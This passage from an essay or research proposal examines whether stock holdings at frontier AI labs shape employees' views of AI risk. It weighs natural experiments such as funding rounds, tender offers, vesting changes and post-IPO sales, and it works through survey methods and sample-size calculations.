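| Karlan and Zinman | Loan default | Not significant, but possibly large | 13–21% less default |
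| Jha and Shayo | Voting for the left | Removed by the lottery | About 6 points more |

Two of these studies also report results in standard deviations, so they are easier to compare. The promise of cheaper future loans changed default by 0.08 standard deviations, and the financial assets changed Israelis' attitudes to the peace process by 0.11. In the earlier example of selection, a weak link between optimism and the inclination to join a lab produced a gap of 0.58 standard deviations. That link was invented, but it shows how easily selection could outweigh an influence of the size found in these experiments.

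If 30% of a group favour faster AI development, shifting everyone's underlying opinion by 0.11 of a standard deviation would raise the figure to about 34%. That would be 4 points of the hypothetical 10-point gap between lab staff and outsiders. The stakes are much too different to use this as a rough estimate of the equity effect.

Jha and Shayo found little difference between the effects of $50 and $100, but Ana's $10 million is almost 17 doublings above $100. If each doubling adds nothing, the effect on her vote stays at about 6 points. If each adds one point, the effect grows to about 23 points, and if each adds two, to about 39. With roughly 500 people receiving each amount, the experiment could easily have missed a two-point difference. Jha and Shayo acknowledge that larger stakes might create incentives that theirs did not.

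Expertise could instead weaken equity's effect on lab researchers' views. The assets changed attitudes to peace by 0.16 of a standard deviation among people who hadn't recently traded shares, compared with 0.11 among all participants. If owning shares changes attitudes by teaching people about markets, researchers who already follow their industry closely may have less to learn from it. But the securitisation managers were specialists too, and they still made a shared mistake.

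Lab staff also chose their stakes, while a lottery estimates an asset's effect on people in general, including many who would never have wanted it. People who seek out lab stock may already be so confident in the company that owning it could hardly increase their confidence, or they may be the people most easily swayed by a rising price. The fourth group in the imaginary lab experiment, people who got stock without asking for it, would help to settle this.

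Finally, the voters in Israel and England were scattered across their countries, whereas lab employees with stock work together and may influence each other's views. Suppose stock directly raises support for faster development by 4 points, and each person also moves by half as much as their average colleague. If everyone at a lab owns stock, support rises by 8 points because each person's shift also moves their colleagues. If a lottery gave stock to only half the staff, support would rise by 6 points among owners and 2 among the rest. Researchers comparing the two groups would report an effect of 4 points, half the rise that occurs when everyone owns stock.

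## Natural experiments that AI labs offer

Ordinary pay rules at frontier labs sometimes have an effect similar to assigning stock at random. Two people who start work a few weeks apart may receive very different numbers of shares, and a company may let one employee sell while a colleague has to wait. If such people had similar views beforehand, a later difference in their views is evidence that equity affects them. That difference would probably understate the full effect, since employees with little stock may still pick up opinions from colleagues with a lot.

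Researchers who get the lock-up or vesting cliff rules wrong will put people in the wrong groups. Anthropic's lock-up terms come from its prospectus, but the only source for the length of its cliff is one former employee. What we know about OpenAI's cliff comes from unnamed sources.

### Hires on either side of a funding round

If a lab promises each new researcher the same dollar value of stock and converts it into shares at the latest price, researchers hired after a funding round raises the price get fewer shares. In Anthropic's recent rounds, investors paid $14.10 a share in September 2025, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May 2026, adjusted for a later stock split, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

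Carla and David are hypothetical researchers who take identical jobs at Anthropic, each promised $2 million in restricted stock units. Carla gets her units just before the May round and David gets his just after it.

| | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Price used for the grant | $25.91 | $58.90 |
| Units received | 77,190 | 33,956 |
| Value just after the round | $4.55 million | $2.00 million |
| Value at the IPO price of $83 | $6.41 million | $2.82 million |

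If selection and the job fully explain lab staff's views, people in Carla's position should on average agree with people in David's, because they wanted the same job at nearly the same time and now do the same work. If equity matters, Carla's group should trust Anthropic more than David's group does and be less willing to see it slow down alone.

But the difference could be very small. Carla's stake is 2.27 times David's, or about 1.2 doublings. If each doubling adds one percentage point to the share of people who trust the lab, the two groups would differ by only 1.2 points. Finding no difference would be evidence against an effect that grows steeply with the stake, but not against one that appears as soon as someone owns any stock.

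The main threat is that the lab may not price its grants this way. Anthropic's board revalues the shares between rounds. Protos reports that after 30 June the board granted about 91 million units worth $5.8 billion, or roughly $64 each. Protos calculates that the value had reached about $71.43 by 30 September, dividing a $2 billion donation expense by the 28 million shares donated. If the board had already raised the price to $50 before the May round, Carla's $2 million would have bought 40,000 units, only 18% more than David's. Researchers would need the actual grant prices from the company.

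The round itself may also affect who joins and when. Candidates who heard about it in advance could have hurried to sign, and a company worth almost $1 trillion may attract different applicants afterwards. A safer comparison would include only people who accepted their offers before news of the round got out, and whose grants came before or after it because of notice periods or board meeting dates. They would resemble Karlan and Zinman's borrowers, who learned their true interest rate only after applying.

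Anthropic's donation matching has a cut-off date too. For staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, the company gives one share to charity for each share the employee donates. If earlier staff have better terms, people hired just before and after that date could own the same amount of stock but control very different amounts of charitable money. Comparing their views would help test whether pledged equity affects beliefs. But Anthropic was still small in 2024, so few people joined near the cut-off.

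### Changes in the share price

Since the IPO, Anthropic's staff have been able to see the value of their stakes change daily. On 20 November the shares closed at $88.30, down about 9% from the previous day. An employee with 100,000 shares lost about $890,000 on paper, while a colleague with 1,000 shares lost about $8,900. Both read the same news and could talk to the same people at work.

Suppose that after a long slump, trust in the lab falls from 70% to 62% among employees with large stakes and from 60% to 57% among those with small ones. The drops are 8 and 3 points, so we would attribute the 5-point difference to the stock. This assumes that both groups would have reacted to the news in about the same way if equity had no effect. They don't need to have started with the same level of trust.

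That condition might fail because the largest holders are mostly early hires, who may interpret bad news about the company differently. Researchers could check whether the two groups' views moved together in months when the share price barely changed.

Price changes caused by AI news are a bigger problem. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that the S&P 500 had just fallen for a sixth day and that South Korea's main index dropped 4.7% on 20 November, so the slump went well beyond one company. But one strategist it quoted expected investors to lower their valuations of AI stocks in general. Employees could have had the same doubts about AI regardless of what equity they held.

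A fall in the share price caused only by too many sellers would be more useful, because employees would learn nothing new about AI from it. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four dates on which a combined total of up to 1.3 billion more shares leave the lock-up: 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. But traders also know the dates and may push the price down well before each one.

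To measure how a fall in the share price affects employees' views, researchers would need to be running a short monthly questionnaire before any large price move. The fall would also have to last. Anthropic's shares went from a low on 25 November to a record high eight days later, and few people would have revised their opinion of AI risk and then revised it back in that time.

### Who may sell in a tender offer

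A tender offer comes close to isolating the equity effect, because it lets some employees exchange stock for cash of equal value while keeping the same job. Only employees who had held their shares for at least two years could sell in OpenAI's October 2025 offer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. That rule allowed someone who had held shares for 25 months to sell, but not a colleague who had held them for 23.

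If only selection and the job shape people's views, these two groups should still agree after the sale. If equity matters, the group that could sell should become less inclined to believe what is good for OpenAI's stock. The change might be slow or incomplete, since people in Jha and Shayo's experiment who had to sell their assets before the election voted much like those who kept them.

Researchers should compare all employees who were allowed to sell shares with all who were not. Comparing those who sold with those who chose not to would be misleading, because people who have lost faith in the company have more reason to sell. If trust in the company is 3 points lower among employees who were allowed to sell, and 60% of them sold, then selling lowered trust by 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points among those who sold. This assumes that permission to sell did not affect the trust of people who kept their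 shares.

The October 2025 sale was badly timed for this purpose. The two-year cut-off fell in October 2023, weeks before the board crisis at OpenAI, so people who joined shortly after the cut-off chose the company in very different circumstances. If the two years run from the day shares vest, the one-year cliff that OpenAI then had would move the cut-off to people hired around October 2022, just before ChatGPT made the company famous. In either case, researchers could use only people hired within a few weeks of each other, and there may be too few of them.

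OpenAI's next sale looks like a better natural experiment. Walter (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Aktie* that the company bought back about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees last summer, at a valuation of $852 billion. Investors had already paid that price in March, so the sale gave staff little new information about what their shares were worth. If the two-year rule still applied, the cut-off fell in the summer of 2024, far from both events.

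A limit on how much equity each person may sell could provide another comparison. OpenAI raised its limit from $10 million to $30 million for the 2025 sale because investors asked it to, a reason unrelated to employees' opinions. But only about 75 people reached the new limit, too few for a useful survey.

Sellers can also regret their timing. Ana sold 8,000 Anthropic shares for about $207,000 in the April 2026 tender offer. A month later, those shares would have been worth $471,000 at the price investors paid in the next round. Anger at missing the gain could change how a seller feels about her employer, apart from the effect of owning less of it.

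### Why a cliff is a weak test

The day an employee passes her cliff, when her first equity vests, might seem an ideal time to look for a change in her views. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's cliff is six months, so the first instalment of a four-year grant worth $4 million would be $500,000.

But she has known the date since she accepted the job. If there is a 1% chance that she will leave or lose her job in the final month, her first instalment is already worth 99% of $500,000, or $495,000, a month before it vests. Reaching the cliff adds only $5,000 to its expected value. If the stock changes her views, most of the change has probably happened gradually over the previous five months, while she was also learning about the models and getting to know her colleagues. A sudden change at six months would suggest that formal ownership matters, but we would learn little if her views stayed the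 same.

An unexpected change to the cliff is more informative. OpenAI cut its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was removing the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The article adds that xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. If stock at OpenAI now vests monthly, a new employee with a $4 million grant who leaves after four months keeps about $333,000 instead of nothing, while one who stays the full four years gains nothing from the change.

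Removing the vesting cliff mainly changes how much equity employees give up by leaving early. Researchers could compare people hired in the months before the removal with people hired in the months after. If the old cliff kept worried newcomers in their jobs, more of them should now leave during their first six months, and those who stay should appear less worried about AI risk as a group. If owning stock changes beliefs, individual newcomers' answers should shift sooner than they did under the cliff. If neither effect exists, both groups should leave at the same rate and give similar answers.

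Nusca (2025) explains in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that the company wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. Staff who feel safer may be more willing to admit that they are worried about AI risk, so a survey could find more worry even if nobody had changed their mind. The new rule may also attract people who are less sure about staying. For these reasons, it is a better test of who leaves than of what employees believe.

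### Listing, lock-ups and scheduled sales

Anthropic's IPO gave its staff a way to sell their shares, while OpenAI's employees are still waiting for an IPO. Asking both groups the same questions before and after Anthropic's listing could show whether Anthropic staff's views moved closer to outsiders' as they sold, while OpenAI staff's did not. If views depended only on who joins, we would expect no such change. Anthropic's seven founders have a longer lock-up than other staff, but they are too few and too unusual to serve as a comparison group.

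Employees had probably thought about their new wealth for months by the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an IPO. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* later reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual.

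The main threat to this comparison is the other news that came out around the time of the filings. Anthropic called for a way to pause development in June, three days after its confidential filing, according to Hindustan Times. Less than a week later, OpenAI's leaders published a similar post the day the company disclosed its own filing. If employees became more worried in June, we couldn't tell whether they were reacting to the prospect of an IPO or to what their companies had said about AI.

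Employees received voting rights as well as the chance to sell their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special class of shares for staff other than the founders, which carry votes on a few matters and have no financial value. If employees feel a greater sense of ownership after the listing, it might come partly from those votes.

Later sales should give researchers a much better test. International Business Times reports that staff can sell up to another 35% of their holdings after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most will have to use a 10b5-1 plan, a written schedule that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance. US rules require them to wait at least 30 days after setting up a plan before selling, but Anthropic is making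 many employees wait 60.

Suppose 400 employees all sign plans in the same week to sell half of their stock, half of them in July and the rest in September. A survey in August would compare people who had already sold with people who were about to, and both groups would have heard the same news since an earlier survey in May. If equity affects beliefs, the September sellers' answers should be more favourable to Anthropic than the July sellers', by a wider margin than any in May.

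Employees choose their sale dates, so the July group may have been less confident in the company from the start. Asking everyone the same questions when they sign would show whether it was. A price condition could also stop some sales, so researchers should group people by planned sale date, not by whether they sold.

Researchers will also have to distinguish the dates when staff can sell shares from those for other shareholders. Gulf News says the 15 December release is for investors who own less than 0.5% of the company. A study that treated it as a date when all employees could sell more would probably find nothing, because most staff have to wait for the annual results. Even the founders can sell on more than one date. Financial Express says they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on the 180th day after the prospectus if that comes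 sooner.

### People who own a former employer's stock

Someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and keeps vested OpenAI stock has a financial interest in a company where she no longer works. There may be a fair number of such people. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites a venture capital firm's finding that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. These ratios don't show how many people moved, and they are from before June 2025.

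Researchers could compare people who made the same move, such as from OpenAI to Anthropic, but kept different amounts of stock in their old employer, and ask them to rate their trust in both companies from 0 to 10. Suppose those with a lot of OpenAI stock give OpenAI an average of 5 and Anthropic 7, while those with little give OpenAI 3 and Anthropic 7. OpenAI trails Anthropic by 2 points in the first group and 4 in the second, so the extra stock goes with 2 more points of trust in OpenAI relative to Anthropic. Because each person rates both companies, someone who trusts everybody doesn't distort the result.

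If only their new colleagues and work affected their views, former OpenAI employees who now share an employer should rate OpenAI about equally, however much of its stock they own. But people who own more OpenAI stock usually worked there longer and may have left with warmer memories. Those who disliked the company most may also have sold their shares first. OpenAI's tender offers could help separate the effect of owning stock from these differences, because they included former employees. A two-year rule would let some of them sell and make others wait, whatever they thought of the company.

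Coxon held OpenAI stock when he denounced OpenAI, but a single person can't show how trust varies with the size of a stake.

Google DeepMind makes some departing researchers wait for months on full pay before they join a rival. They presumably keep any Google stock they already own, but lose daily contact with colleagues and unreleased models. If their views change during those months, leaving the job is a more likely cause than equity. But preparing to join a rival could also change their views, and a survey might reach only a few dozen of them.

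### Two events at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and for several days staff had reason to fear that the sale would collapse. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days.

If employees signed the letter to protect their equity, those with more valuable stock should have signed sooner or at a higher rate than colleagues with little to sell. If they signed mainly out of loyalty to Altman or fear for their jobs, the size of their stakes should have made little difference. But almost everybody signed. Even if everyone in the richer half of the company signed, at least 82% of the other half must have too. The order of signatures might be more informative, but employees were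 watching what their colleagues did, and those with the most stock may also have been closest to Altman.

The letter was also about who should run OpenAI. An employee could sign because she trusted Altman more than the board and still think AI was extremely dangerous. Without survey answers from the same employees before the crisis, the letter can't show whether money had affected their views of AI risk.

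Six months later, OpenAI changed what some of its former employees could lose by criticising it. In May 2024, journalists revealed that the company had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused risked losing vested equity. OpenAI then said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from their agreements except where OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them.

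The release did not change how many shares anyone owned. If owning stock shapes beliefs, former employees should have believed the same things immediately after the release as before it. If the terms had kept them quiet, public criticism should have increased while their private opinions stayed the same. For example, the share who distrusted OpenAI in anonymous surveys might have stayed at 40% while the share who said so publicly rose from 5% to 15%. Former staff of other labs could serve as a comparison group, since the release did not affect them.

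Here too the news interferes with the test, because learning about the agreements gave people a new reason to distrust OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead its safety work, also left that month and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. An increase in criticism could reflect either event. Nobody seems to have collected anonymous answers from former staff before the release, so the only evidence is who spoke publicly and when. We may be able to learn something from it about former staff's willingness to speak, but very little about what they believed.

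### A study that starts before the job offer

All of these comparisons would work better if researchers knew what people thought about AI risk before they joined a lab. An outside organisation could survey applicants at their final interview, before anyone knows who will get an offer, and repeat the survey a year later with those who joined, those who declined and those the lab rejected. The lab would never see any individual's answers.

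Suppose the applicants answered a question about trust as follows. The percentages are invented.

| Group | Trusted the lab before the decision | Trust it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 55% | 66% |
| Declined an offer | 45% | 47% |
| Rejected by the lab | 53% | 54% |

People who accepted offers were already 10 points more trusting than those who declined, so the candidates selected themselves. If four in five offers led to a hire, average trust among everyone with an offer was 53%, the same as among rejected applicants, so the lab did not favour trusting candidates. Over the year, trust rose by 11 points among those who joined and by 2 among those who declined, so the job and equity together added about 9 points.

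Researchers would still have to divide those 9 points, and accidents of pay can help. With everyone's original views already on record, they could compare new hires like Carla and David, or compare employees who could sell in a tender offer with those who could not. They should also invite some researchers who never applied, since the study would otherwise miss opinions like Ben's.

The baseline may be somewhat biased. An applicant who hopes for a few million dollars of stock already has a reason to think well of the lab. She may also suspect that the recruiter will see her answers, even if the researchers promise otherwise. Surveying potential applicants months earlier would reduce both problems, though many of them would never apply.

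The survey should record people's stakes in bands, such as under $1 million, $1 million to $5 million, $5 million to $20 million and above $20 million, because exact figures would make employees easy to identify. It should also ask when employees received each grant and when they can sell it.

Opinions alone won't show whether an optimistic employee is biased or well informed. Dated forecasts can help, because events eventually show how accurate they were. Researchers might ask for the chance that a particular lab will disclose, before 1 July 2027, that one of its agents broke into an outside system. Suppose Ana says 10% and Ben says 30%. A standard way to score them, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

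- If it happens, Ana scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.
- If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.10² = 0.01 and Ben scores 0.30² = 0.09.

A survey could ask lab employees with large and small equity stakes to forecast bad events, then score their accuracy, with lower scores being better. It would need dozens of questions, because either group could do well on a single one by luck. If 30% of the events happened, and employees with large stakes had given them an average chance of 10% while colleagues with small stakes had said 28%, the first group would look biased. If inside information explained the optimism of lab staff, they should instead be more accurate than outsiders. This works only for nearer and smaller events, because forecasts of extinction can't be scored in time to be useful.

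### Protecting the people who answer

The randomised-response method can let an employee who fears her employer answer honestly. Before answering whether she thinks her lab is reckless, she rolls a die in private. She says yes if she rolls a 1, says no if she rolls a 6, and tells the truth on any other roll. Nobody else can tell whether her answer is her real view, because a yes, for example, might mean only that she rolled a 1.

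The researchers can still estimate the share of people who think the lab is reckless. One-sixth of people say yes because of the die, and two-thirds tell the truth. If 40% say yes, that share is (0.40 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667 = 0.35, or 35%. To be as precise as a survey that asked the question directly, this one would need about 2.4 times as many people.

A list question hides each employee's answer in a total. Half of the employees see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "My lab is reckless." If the first group agrees with 1.80 statements on average and the second with 2.15, about 35% agree with the fifth. This method is even less precise. With 784 people and totals that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question.

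Both methods also make it harder to see whether a particular person has changed her mind, and seeing that is the main reason to follow people over time. It would make sense to reserve them for one or two questions that are dangerous to answer and to ask the rest directly, with an outside organisation holding the codes that link each person's answers over time.

### How many people a study would need

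Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two equal groups, they need this many answers in each:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is modest: if 30% of one group favoured faster development, about 37% of the other would.

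If 15% of the people invited reply, getting 392 answers would take about 2,600 invitations. Getting that many from each of two groups would take about 5,200, which means inviting almost everyone at Anthropic.

A baseline survey can nearly halve the number of people the study needs. If people's earlier answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, the earlier answers account for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in the later ones. Adjusting for them leaves 51% of the variation, so each group needs 392 × 0.51, or about 200 people, instead of 392. If 15% of those invited reply to the first survey and 70% of those reply to the second, each group needs about 1,900 invitations.

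Halving the effect a study must detect quadruples the sample it needs. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.11 standard deviations in Jha and Shayo's experiment would take about 1,300 answers in each group, or 660 with a baseline. A study of a tender offer also needs a larger sample if only some eligible staff sell. If 60% sell and selling changes views by 0.2 standard deviations, eligible and ineligible staff differ by just 0.12 on average, and a study without a baseline needs almost 1,100 answers from each group.

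A low response rate would make it hard for the funding-round comparison to detect small differences. International Business Times reports that Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which works out to roughly 280 more people a month. Surveying everyone who joined within two months before or after a round would therefore give about 560 people in each group. If all of them answered, the study could detect a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. If 15% answered, each group would have about 83 people, and the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.43 standard deviations or more.

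### What could go ahead

| Comparison | What researchers would need | Who could run it | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round | Grant prices and dates | A lab working with outside researchers | Possible, but probably too small a contrast |
| Share price | A short monthly survey with stake bands | An independent survey group | Possible now at Anthropic |
| Tender offer | Dates when employees could sell | A lab, or outsiders who ask staff for the dates | Promising if OpenAI holds another |
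| Removed cliff | Joining and leaving dates | A lab, or outsiders using career profiles | Useful for departures, weak for beliefs |
| Scheduled sales | Sale plans and answers from the day of signing | Outside researchers with Anthropic's help | Promising from mid-2027 |
| Former employer's stock | Contact with people who have moved | An independent survey group | Possible, with a small sample |
| OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 | Signatures and public statements | Anyone | Too late for anonymous answers |
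| Applicants | Repeated surveys over at least a year | A university or forecasting organisation | Slow, but best at separating selection |

Scheduled sales and tender offers test the equity effect most directly because they replace employees' stock with cash. The applicant study measures selection better, and its baseline answers would also strengthen the tests based on sales and tender offers.

Labs have the staff lists, equity grant records and share sale dates that would make these studies easy to organise, but staff may not trust a survey their employer helped arrange. A university team could ask a lab to forward the invitations, then collect the answers on the university's own system. Altman and Amodei have pledged to give outside safety evaluators early access to their systems. The pledge doesn't cover employee surveys, but a company that lets outsiders test its models could presumably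 let researchers survey its staff.

Researchers could start without any lab's permission by surveying doctoral students in machine learning a year before they look for jobs. If one in ten later joined a frontier lab, a sample of 2,000 students would include about 200 future employees. At a 15% response rate, reaching that sample size would take about 13,300 invitations. AI Impacts and O'Donovan and colleagues have each sent more than that. The students would first answer before they had applied to a lab or owned any of its stock.
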